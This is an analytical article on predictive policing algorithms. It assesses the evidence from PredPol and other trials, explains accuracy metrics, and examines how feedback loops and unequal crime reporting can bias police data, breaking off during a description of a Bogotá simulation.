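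Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the algorithm reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by 7.4 percent, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The estimated reduction for patrols using the analysts' boxes was 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the algorithm could plausibly have reduced these crimes by anywhere from 1 to 14 percent, while the effect of the analysts' boxes could have been anywhere from an 11 percent fall to a 4 percent rise.

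PredPol co-founders Brantingham and Mohler later acknowledged, in a 2018 paper with Valasik titled *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, that the precision was "insufficient to conclude" that the algorithm had reduced crime by more than the analysts had. But the paper's introduction describes the trials as evidence that algorithms "double the amount of crime prevented".

The 7.4 percent figure is an estimate of the difference in crime between an average day's patrol in the boxes and no patrol there at all, not between algorithm days and analyst days. The researchers based it on a comparison of the number of crimes each day with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, they found about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes of patrol.

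This method is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because only the maps were randomly assigned, not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had no calls to answer. They would have had less time to spare on days with many burglaries and thefts, so crime would have been higher on days with less patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem. By the paper's totals, Foothill averaged 5.6 crimes a day under both methods, and North Hollywood averaged 8.7 with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. (The totals for Southwest leave out some shifts, so they can't be compared fairly.) These differences are tiny, but the trials were too short to rule out the gap of about four percentage points between the two published estimates.

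CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, nevertheless rates the programme "Promising" based on this trial. It describes the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols. Mohler and colleagues did not find such a reduction, and the 2018 paper says the data cannot show one.

Five of the seven authors had a stake in PredPol, and the other two worked for the LAPD and Kent Police. Together they projected that using the algorithm across Los Angeles would save about $17 million a year, counting costs to victims as well as to the police and courts. That estimate is relative to having no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, patrolling the boxes chosen by analysts would have saved about $8 million.

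Even if the reduction was real, it may not have lasted once PredPol became routine. During the trials, officers logged nine or ten hours a day in each division's boxes, in stops that averaged 20 minutes. By January 2019, most visits lasted less than a minute, and the total was only about two hours per division per day if spread evenly across the city. (The later figures come from GPS, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

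Jabri found that patrols in PredPol's boxes reduced serious crime, which is better evidence that these systems could work. But the study did not test whether a simpler way of choosing boxes would have worked as well.

### The Plainfield test

The Markup was able to test PredPol's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, because the police there had hardly used it. The reporters removed the 129 predictions that coincided with a recorded police visit, which left 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that box during that shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged each box to 600 by 600 feet, which favoured the software.

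For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions were correct, or 0.6 percent. For burglary, 0.1 percent were correct. Including the boxes that officers had visited made no significant difference. PredPol did not respond to the findings.

These figures look far worse than those from Los Angeles and Kent, but they measure something else. The Markup's success rate is the share of boxes in which a crime occurred. Mohler and colleagues reported the capture rate, the share of crimes that occurred in a box. When a department has many more boxes than crimes, the success rate is bound to be low. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the types PredPol was predicting there. If every one of them had matched a single prediction, the success rate would still have been only 1.4 percent. (It could go a little higher because boxes overlapped. The 32 correct predictions for robbery and assault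 matched only 20 crimes.)

The algorithm would have looked poor by this measure even in Southwest, where it did twice as well as the analyst. It captured 46 crimes there with about 4,680 boxes, so at most 1 percent of the boxes contained a crime.

The number of boxes also affects the success rate. Plainfield averaged 80 predictions a day, while Niles, Illinois, with about half the population, averaged 231. If a department kept only its highest-scoring boxes, its success rate would probably rise without any change to the algorithm.

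The success rate still matters to the people being policed, because it shows how many boxes officers would have to patrol for each crime they might prevent. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crimes where they do not occur is "a destructive issue", since sending police somewhere can itself cause harm. Each prediction covered a shift of more than 11 hours, which Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, said defeated the purpose of getting officers to the right place at the right time.

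### Taking the size of the boxes into account

PredPol had a higher capture rate in Plainfield than in Southwest. In Plainfield, it captured 34 of the 336 crimes (10 percent), including 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults and 8 of the 116 burglaries.

But a high capture rate is easy to achieve with enough boxes. A forecast that marked the whole city would capture every crime and be useless. Researchers often correct for this with the predictive accuracy index (PAI), which *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) defines as:

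PAI = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the boxes, N is the number in the whole region, a is the area of the boxes and A is the area of the region. Boxes placed at random would have a PAI of about 1. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (2020) points out that if two forecasts capture the same share of crime, the one that covers less ground has the higher PAI and is more practical for patrols.

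In Southwest, the algorithm's PAI was 3.5 and the analyst's was 1.6. In Maidstone, the algorithm scored 85 and the analyst 60. Maidstone is more than ten times the size of Southwest and includes a lot of countryside, so almost any box in a town there would beat a random one. The algorithm's forecasts were therefore not necessarily 24 times better in Maidstone, even though its score was 24 times as high. Mohler and colleagues warn against comparing PAI between regions for this kind of reason. PAI is more useful for comparing methods in the same place.

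The Markup did not calculate a PAI for Plainfield, but its figures allow a rough estimate. PredPol made 5,766 predictions of robbery and assault over 297 days, or about 19 a day. Each lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes, so about nine were active at any moment. At the enlarged size, nine boxes would cover about 2 percent of the city's six square miles. The predictions captured 14 percent of robberies and assaults, so the PAI is about 7. For burglary, about 16 boxes were active at a time. They covered about 3.5 percent of the city and captured 7 percent of burglaries, which gives a PAI of about 2.

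Both estimates are probably too low, because boxes for overlapping shifts could mark the same place and so cover less ground than assumed here. They are also based on only 20 and 8 captured crimes. Burglary is a particularly hard test, because the reporters needed a time to match each break-in to a shift, and victims often do not know when it happened.

The Markup concluded that PredPol's predictions were "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". This is reasonable for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Still, random guessing is easy to beat. The Markup cites a study in Seattle that found half of reported crime on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks over 14 years. Marking those blocks would have captured about 11 times as much crime as marking the same number at random, although the study identified them with hindsight. A better test would compare PredPol's predictions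 in Plainfield with those from a simple count of past crimes there. The Markup has published its data and code, which would help with such a test.

### The Philadelphia trial

Ratcliffe and colleagues, who had no financial stake in the software, set out to find what police should do with a forecast once they have one. They randomly assigned 20 Philadelphia police districts to four groups of five:

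- officers heard about HunchLab's boxes at roll call and went there when they could
- officers heard about the boxes, and a marked police car patrolled them full time
- officers heard about the boxes, and an unmarked car patrolled them full time
- officers worked as usual, without the software

HunchLab marked three boxes in each district for one eight-hour shift a day. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015. After a new random assignment, it covered violent crime for three months the following winter.

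Property crime in and immediately around the boxes was 31 percent lower in the districts with marked cars than in the control districts. The 95 percent interval ran from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher, so the result was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract calls it a substantial benefit. Using unmarked cars or telling officers about the boxes at roll call made little difference. The roll-call method was the closest of the three to how PredPol asked departments to use its predictions. Recorded violent crime was higher in the marked-car and roll-call groups than in the control group, but the numbers were so small that this could easily have been chance.

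The trial was difficult because crime is rare in such small areas. In the control districts, about 40 percent of daytime shifts had no property crime, so HunchLab had nothing to predict. Over the summer, the boxes and the cells around them captured 68 of the control districts' 489 property crimes. That was 14 percent of the crime in about 7 percent of the area, or about twice what randomly placed boxes would be expected to capture.

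The boxes alone had average PAIs of 8 to 25, depending on the district, but daily scores varied greatly and the averages excluded days without crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues also used the prediction efficiency index, which compares a forecast with the best possible one covering the same area. HunchLab's average scores on this index were between 0.18 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, had used both measures in a forecasting competition described in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (2018).

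HunchLab would probably have done better in normal use. The researchers made it mark three boxes even in quiet districts, and they let it vary the boxes slightly at random because officers in another city had grown bored of returning to the same places.

Even a clear fall in crime would not have shown that the software was responsible. The control districts had no extra car, so the trial could not separate the effect of HunchLab's choice of boxes from the effect of a police car patrolling a few blocks all day. Sending the same car to the blocks with the most crime the year before might have worked just as well.

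### The Shreveport trial

A 2012 trial in Shreveport came closer to testing the forecast itself. The research organisation RAND describes it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014). The police built their own model, which estimated the probability of property crime in each 400-foot square over the coming month. Its inputs included recent property crime, vandalism, 911 calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole.

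Six districts took part for 29 weeks, and all could use overtime for special operations against property crime. Three randomly chosen districts sent officers to squares the model had marked. The other three sent theirs to places where crimes had recently clustered, as the department normally did.

Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in districts that used the model and about 24 in those that did not, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference was not statistically significant. RAND calculated that the trial was too small to detect a reduction of less than about 30 percent, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

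The districts also did not follow the plan consistently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400. In the first four months, two of the three districts using the model had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts. Officers in those two districts had put more effort into the patrols and focused on talking to residents and gathering tips. RAND warned that the difference in crime could be due to these tactics, the extra hours or ordinary variation.

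The model itself may have added little. When the police checked it against crimes from late 2011, the marked squares captured 48 percent of property crime, but that figure means little without knowing how much of the area the squares covered. Each square was supposed to have at least a 40 percent chance of a crime in a given month, but only about 20 percent had one. The marked squares also changed little from month to month, and RAND's researchers heard officers say they already knew where the hot spots were.

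There is good evidence that concentrating patrols in high-crime places can reduce crime. CrimeSolutions rates the practice "Effective", its higher rating, for crime overall. But forecasting software has not been shown to identify better places to patrol than an ordinary map of past crime does. In July 2026, the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described the results of place-based prediction as mixed.

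### Scoring predictions against police records

All these tests judged predictions by the crimes that police recorded. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport the types of crime in the study, but argue that the comparison between the algorithm and the analysts was fair because underreporting affected both equally.

If burglary is equally common in two neighbourhoods but residents of one report twice as many burglaries, a method that puts all its boxes in that neighbourhood will seem about twice as accurate as one that puts them all in the other. An algorithm trained on police records can therefore score well partly by learning where people are more likely to report crime.

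Estimates of crime reduction also rely on police records. If patrols make residents more willing to call the police, or if officers record offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, recorded crime may rise while actual crime falls. Detecting such errors requires a count of crime that does not depend on the police. Victimisation surveys provide one nationally, but their samples are far too small to measure crime in a single 500-foot box.

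## What goes wrong when a system learns from arrests?

The number of arrests in a district depends on how many offences people commit there and what share of them lead to an arrest. Suppose police make 20 drug arrests in a district in a year. People there may have committed 1,000 drug offences, of which 2 percent led to an arrest, or 2,000, of which 1 percent did. A model trained only on arrests gets the same number in both cases, so it cannot distinguish more drug crime from more policing. Adding more years of arrests does not solve this, because each year's total depends on the same two unknowns.

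Enforcement can also change much faster than behaviour. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on New York, where police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. Over those years the department adopted "broken windows" policing and moved its marijuana enforcement from transit and tourist areas towards public housing. Its housing police went from making no such arrests to making 3,769. A model trained on these records would have counted the change as a 21-fold rise in the offence and marked housing projects as new hot spots.

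The person-based lists in Chicago, Los Angeles and Pasco County used arrests directly. PredPol's standard data feed did not, but officer-initiated crime reports have the same problem.

### The Oakland simulation

Drug use is one of the few offences that researchers can estimate without police records, because health surveys ask about it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used such survey estimates to examine what PredPol's published algorithm would predict from police drug records in Oakland, California.

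They first estimated how many drug users lived in each grid square of Oakland. They combined answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real ones. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, so the number of users in a square depended mostly on how many people lived there.

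In police records, drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of the patrols.

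This result reveals little about the aftershock formula itself. HRDAG, which published the researchers' answers to their critics, says any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the same records. The result also doesn't show that PredPol would have been worse than Oakland's existing policing, because Lum and Isaac compared the predictions with estimated drug use, not with where officers were already going.

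The first version of the simulation assumed that patrols did not affect how many drug crimes police recorded. In a second version, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the recorded crimes in each flagged square and fed the extra records back into the algorithm on later days. The gap between the algorithm's predicted crime rates for the flagged squares and for the rest of the city then grew wider than it had with the original data. Lum and Isaac chose the 20 percent as an assumption about how officers behave and did not measure it in Oakland.

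### Objections to the simulation

Lum and Isaac used Oakland's crime reports for drug offences, including incidents that led to no arrest, so their data were close to what PredPol would have received. Some critics said that they had used arrests, whereas PredPol used crime reports. The article does call the records arrests, but HRDAG explains that this was a simplification.

Another objection was that the survey-based map shows where drug users live, while people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. HRDAG replied that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. This only partly answers the objection, since police are more likely to come across outdoor drug use. However, the second simulation does not depend on the map. If patrols add records wherever the algorithm sends them,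 the records will become less representative even if they were accurate at first.

PredPol objected that it advised customers not to predict drug crime, though at least four did so anyway. Brantingham and colleagues argued that most place-based systems use crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. They called work like the Oakland study hypothetical but accepted that it showed a need to check for biased arrests.

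In *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, a reply to critics published in The Appeal, Lum and Isaac pointed to signs of wider demand for drug predictions. Hamden, Connecticut, had asked PredPol and other vendors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. A team led by PredPol co-founder George Mohler had also won prizes in a federal forecasting contest whose "street crime" category included drug offences. A newer company, CivicScape, pledged not to predict drug crime because it thought the bias in the records was too hard to remove.

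The Oakland police never deployed PredPol, although the city had budgeted $158,400 for it over two years. According to The Appeal, the department cancelled the plan after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

PredPol's objection is still partly valid. The simulation is a reasonable guide to departments that predicted drug crime, but a poor guide to those that predicted only vehicle crime, as Los Angeles did by 2019.

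### Why a 60–40 split does not correct itself

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out mathematically when a feedback loop will occur. It uses an urn model, a standard tool in probability, in which drawing a ball changes what is in the urn for the next draw.

The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each past crime record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds an offence, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. At first, only patrols create records in the model, so the district without the officer adds no balls that day.

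Suppose A has 60 past records and B has 40, but crime is now equally common in both, and the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding an offence on a visit to either. Over the next 100 days, the officer can expect to spend 60 days in A and find six offences, and 40 days in B and find four. The totals become 66 and 44, which is still a 60–40 split. The new records seem to confirm the old ones, however long this continues. If the officer had instead divided the days equally, each district would have added five records, and the totals would have moved gradually towards 50–50.

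The 60–40 split is an average over many possible histories. In any one history, early luck moves the split up or down before it settles. Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's final share would fall between about 50 and 69 percent in 95 percent of histories. With counts of 6 and 4, the range would be about 30 to 86 percent. The true crime rate doesn't affect the result in either case.

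Now suppose a visit to A has an 11 percent chance of turning up an offence, while B's chance is still 10 percent. To match crime, about 52 percent of patrols should go to A. But over the first 100 days, the officer can expect to find 6.6 offences in A and 4 in B, so A accounts for 62 percent of the new records. This raises A's share of the urn, so the officer goes there more often, which raises A's share again. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share eventually approaches 100 percent.

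The same would happen to B if B had slightly more crime, even though it started behind, but it could take an extremely long time. With chances of 11 percent in B and 10 percent in A, and results that followed the averages, B would draw level only after about 65,000 visits. At one visit a day, that is nearly 180 years, far longer than a police department would keep the same software.

The drift can be much faster when the gap is wider and old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data, giving each ball in the urn a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. One district started with 609 drug records and had an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, based on survey data. The other started with 379 records and had an estimated 2.82 incidents a day. If patrols had been divided in proportion to estimated drug use, 56.7 percent would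 have gone to the first district. Within 1,000 simulated days, all of them were going there.

The urn concentrates patrols less than PredPol did, because it still sends the officer to B 40 percent of the time, whereas PredPol selected the highest-scoring boxes. If the officer always went to the district with more records, he or she would never visit B.

### How reports from the public weaken the loop

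Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports provide information about both districts every day. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn, with one weight for reports from the public and another for offences that officers discover. The two weights add up to one. The long-run share of patrols, x, that goes to the district with less crime is then:

x = (1 + k)/2 − √(((1 + k)/2)² − pk)

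Here p is that district's true share of crime, and k is the weighted total of public reports from both districts divided by the weighted difference between the rates at which officers discover offences in each. A larger k means public reports have more influence relative to the feedback from patrols.

For districts with rates of 11 and 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on public reports | Share of patrols sent to the district with 11 percent |
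|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 (officers' discoveries ignored) | 52% |

Even a small weight on public reports prevents the complete runaway, and at equal weights the error is under two percentage points. The starting counts of 60 and 40 also eventually stop mattering, so if the two districts have equal crime, any steady flow of public reports brings the split to 50–50.

The error grows as the districts' crime rates diverge, which is when a department has the most reason to treat them differently. Equal weights would send about 60 percent of patrols to the first of the two Oakland districts instead of 56.7 percent. All these figures are based on the assumption that residents of both districts report crime in proportion to how much occurs.

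### A correction, and the records it needs

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records that officers create, and more of them where patrols are more frequent. The software would keep each officer-initiated record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the 60–40 example, it would keep 40 percent of the records from A and 60 percent of those from B. If the two districts have equal crime, it would keep on average 2.4 of the six offences found in A and 2.4 of the four found in B. The new records would then be evenly split, and the totals would move towards 50–50.

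This wastes more than half of the officers' records in the example. A department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from places patrolled more often, as survey statisticians do with people who were more likely to be sampled. Reports from the public do not need this adjustment because they do not depend on where officers went.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on Lum and Isaac's version of PredPol's algorithm. They ran it 300 times for a simulated year in pairs of Oakland districts. Without the correction, the share of patrols sent to each district varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. Even many reports from the public did not seem to remove the problem. With the correction, the shares stayed around the right level, though they still fluctuated.

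A real department would struggle to apply the correction. It requires knowing which records officers initiated, but PredPol's published data lists did not include that information. It also requires knowing where officers went, which Los Angeles could not measure reliably.

The correction also assumes that officers find offences in proportion to how common they are. Suppose districts A and B have equal drug use, but officers search twice as many people per visit in A. They will find about twice as many drugs per visit there, and the corrected system will end up sending two-thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if this assumption fails.

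### How much more crime do patrols find?

The strength of a feedback loop depends heavily on how much more crime police record where they patrol. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a tool that simulates a system many times under different assumptions. For predictive policing, the simulation generated artificial crimes, sent extra police to the 50 locations with the highest predictions, and trained the model on the crimes the police discovered.

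They assumed that police would discover 80 to 100 percent of crimes in those hotspots and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. They also varied how far a hotspot's effect extended into nearby locations, giving 105 combinations. They measured unfairness as the average percentage difference between districts in how heavily the model targeted them. Averaged across all the combinations, this difference rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end.

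The discovery rate outside the hotspots accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the results, and the rate inside them accounted for about 5 percent. Raising the rate outside the hotspots made the outcome fairer, so She and colleagues suggest sending some officers to places the model has not marked.

They assume that police in a hotspot discover 1.6 to 5 times as large a share of crimes as police elsewhere, which makes a strong feedback loop likely. In Lum and Isaac's simulation, the ratio is 1.2. For car theft, the real ratio is probably close to 1, because most owners report a stolen car wherever the police are. For drug possession, it could be higher than 5. The ratio would also depend on how long officers stayed in the boxes, which in Los Angeles was often under a minute.

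### The distortion varies by offence

Studies that compare arrests with other evidence of offending have found large distortions, but not always in the same direction. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Robinson and colleagues (2022) calculated an "enforcement rate" by dividing the number of marijuana incidents that police recorded by the number of days on which people used the drug, according to the national survey that Lum and Isaac also used. In about 70 percent of the 2,083 counties with data for 2017 to 2019, this rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for white people.

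Part of the gap may come from where people buy marijuana. Among male users aged 18 to 25 living above the poverty line, 35 percent of Black users said they had last bought it in a public place, compared with 20 percent of white users. When Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell from 1,494 to 574. This supports the objection that the Oakland map, which was based on where people live, missed some of what police could see, but a large disparity remains in more than a quarter of counties.

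Counting only incidents that ended in arrest made little difference to the results. So a vendor that switched from arrest records to crime reports for marijuana offenses would remove little of the bias.

The same study found similar disparities in arrests for drink-driving, another offence that Piscataway had PredPol predict. The enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people in 73 percent of counties with data.

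Violent crime shows a different pattern. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, with each person recorded as either Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
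|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, white offenders were considerably more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. Much of the difference came from variation in arrest rates between places. In Memphis, where police identified 89 percent of simple assault offenders as Black, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent of offenders were Black, 54 percent did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

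A system trained on arrests would therefore count only 260 of every 1,000 recorded assaults in Memphis, compared with 540 in Nashville. If both cities recorded the same number of assaults, it would rate Nashville as about twice as dangerous. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because Fogliato and colleagues studied only crimes known to police, and victims in the two cities may report assaults at different rates.

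Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find a suspect. The data contain too little information about investigations or witnesses to show which is right.

Brantingham, PredPol's co-founder, argues in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* that the effect of an officer's racial bias depends on whether it is against a suspect or a victim. An officer biased against a suspect may be more likely to make an arrest or record a more serious offence, which raises the predicted risk at that location and brings more patrols. An officer biased against a victim may record a burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report, which lowers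 the predicted risk and sends patrols elsewhere.

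## Does training on victims' reports and 911 calls remove the bias?

Police records of offences with victims usually begin with a report from the public, so patrols influence these records less than they influence arrests. Victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes that police hear about, and officers at the scene report about 6 percent, according to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

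In a field experiment in Pittsburgh, police patrolled predicted hot spots of violent crime. The researchers argued in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) that reports of serious offences are less likely than other records to depend on whether police are in the area. The patrols also produced few arrests. Officers made only four in 20,000 patrols, as Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova point out in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021).

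Victims' reports omit unreported crimes, which biases the predictions if people in some places report a larger share of crimes than people in others. PredPol ranked places against each other, so if the same share went unreported everywhere, the ranking would be much the same.

### How much crime reaches the police

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), which reports the results of the federal victimisation survey, estimates that police nationwide learned of about 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes in 2024. These figures include crimes that someone other than the victim reported.

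| Offence | Share reported, 2023 | Share reported, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Victims' reporting habits probably didn't change as much in one year as the robbery and rape figures suggest. The Bureau of Justice Statistics was testing a new questionnaire in 2024, so these estimates come from only half the usual sample. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher thought the smaller sample was the most likely reason for the jump in reporting of serious violence. The property crime figures are steadier because the survey records many more of those crimes.

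The difference in reporting rates affects any department that combines offences. By 2019, Los Angeles used PredPol for stolen cars and for thefts from cars, which seem to fall under "other theft" in the survey. If the national rates applied there, a stolen car would be three times as likely as a theft from a car to reach the software. The software would then rank streets with many stolen cars too high relative to streets with many thefts from cars.

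For some crimes, reporting varies little between types of place. Wang and Thompson (2025) found in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* that about 42 percent of burglaries were reported to police in urban areas, 43 percent in suburbs and 44 percent in rural areas. For other theft, the figures were 20, 28 and 31 percent. Robbery was reported more often in urban areas (63 percent) than in suburbs (49 percent). The burglary figures are mildly encouraging for PredPol, but they compare cities with suburbs and rural areas, whereas the software compared blocks within a city.

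### Do Black and poorer victims report more or less?

There is evidence that Black victims report a larger share of crimes than white victims, which would tend to make a model trained on reports overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods and send too many patrols there. There is also evidence that distrust of the police keeps Black victims from calling, which would lead the model to send too few.

Survey estimates suggest that Black victims of violence report at least as often as white victims. In 2023, the police learned of 56 percent of violent crimes against Black people, 48 percent of those against Hispanic people and 42 percent of those against white people. In 2024, the figures were 51, 48 and 48 percent respectively, and the smaller sample makes a gap of three points hard to interpret. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest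 reporting rate, at 44 percent, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other combinations of offender and victim race.

The evidence on income is less consistent. In 2024, households earning less than $25,000 had the highest reporting rate for violent crime, at 56 percent, but in 2023 their rate was 39 percent, compared with 54 percent for households earning $25,000 to $49,999. Research on poor neighbourhoods is also mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite work that linked neighbourhood disadvantage to the reporting of simple assault, but not of robbery or aggravated assault. Tapp and Coen break down reporting by race and income only for violent crime, so their figures do not show whether the reporting of burglary and car theft varies by race or income.

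The best-known evidence that distrust suppresses calls comes from Milwaukee, where white police officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, in 2004. The local press published the story the following February. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) estimates that the city lost about 22,200 calls, using an interrupted time series, which compares the trends in calls before and after an event.

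Michael Zoorob challenged the finding that a police brutality story reduced 911 calls in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020). The estimated decline depended heavily on the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story. That week was a large outlier, and an extreme value at the end of a series can tilt the whole fitted trend. When Zoorob removed it and reran the analysis, the story had no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. Methods that relied less on weeks long after the story also showed no decline.

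*Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), the original researchers' reply, accepts that Zoorob had found a potential outlier and discusses the effects of temperature and season. The story appeared in winter, and if calls normally rise in spring, a level count could hide a real drop. This is a fair point about the raw counts, but the estimate loses its statistical significance when one week is removed, so it is weak evidence of a drop lasting most of a year.

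Research after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020 partly avoids the problem by measuring gunfire without relying on callers. Brown University's *The Ripple Effects of Police Violence on Community Reporting* describes a study of 13 large cities where 911 calls fell while detected gunshots rose, so the drop in calls is unlikely to reflect less shooting. City Journal, criticising research on the same period, argued that such results may reflect a decline in policing rather than in trust.

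The survey and the 911 studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Black victims could report more violent crime than white victims in an average year and still call 911 less often after a notorious beating. The survey could also overstate reporting if people who distrust the police are less willing to talk to a government interviewer.

### An audit that finds no error

Suppose districts A and B each have 100 burglaries a year. Victims report 60 percent of them in A and 40 percent in B. A model trained on crime reports receives 60 burglaries from A and 40 from B. A department that divided its patrols in proportion to those counts would send 60 percent of them to A.

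An auditor checks the forecast against the next year's crime reports. Victims have again reported 60 burglaries in A and 40 in B, so the forecast looks perfect. A second auditor surveys residents, learns that each district had 100 burglaries, and concludes that B should have received half the patrols.

In this example, no officer has made a biased decision, and there is no feedback loop, because patrols do not affect the rate at which victims report crimes. The gap therefore does not grow as it can with arrests, but another ten years of reports would still give the same 60–40 split.

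The effect on individual blocks can be larger. A block in A with 10 burglaries produces six reports, the same number as a block in B with 15. PredPol selected only the highest-scoring cells, so if crime is spread similarly within the two districts, A could receive well over 60 percent of the boxes.

The second auditor's survey would be expensive. At the national rate of about 12 burglaries and trespasses per 1,000 households a year, an auditor who interviewed 1,000 households in each district would find about 12 cases in each, too few to distinguish a 60 percent reporting rate from a 40 percent one. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the auditor would need to interview nearly 8,000 households in each district. By comparison, the 2024 national estimates come from about 69,000 households.

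Surveys have errors too. About 49 percent of the people selected for the 2024 survey answered it, and Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, points out that the survey's confidence intervals do not include uncertainty from the people who did not answer or from inaccurate answers. How interviewers ask the questions also makes a large difference. In 2024 the bureau gave half of the sample an old questionnaire and the other half a new one. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households from the old questionnaire and 138.0 from the new one.

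That is 41 percent more property crime in the same year. If none of the additional crimes had reached the police, the share reported would be about 22 percent instead of 30. The true share is probably between the two, since Asher's *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) found that the gap between the questionnaires was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. Even if the survey's totals are too low, an auditor can still use it to compare districts, as long as it misses a similar share of crime in each.

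### The Bogotá study

Akpinar and colleagues tested the effect of unequal reporting on a whole city. They chose Bogotá, Colombia, because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across all 19 urban districts and, unlike the American survey, has published results for each district. Participants said whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of participants had been victims, and 13 to 33 percent of those victims had reported the crime.

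The survey does not give the time and place of each crime, so the researchers simulated them:

1. They generated six years of possible crimes with an aftershock model whose background crime was concentrated around 14 points on the map.
2. In each district, they randomly kept enough of these to match its population and its victimisation rate. They treated the result as the true crime.
3. They then kept each true crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. The result was the crime that police would know about.

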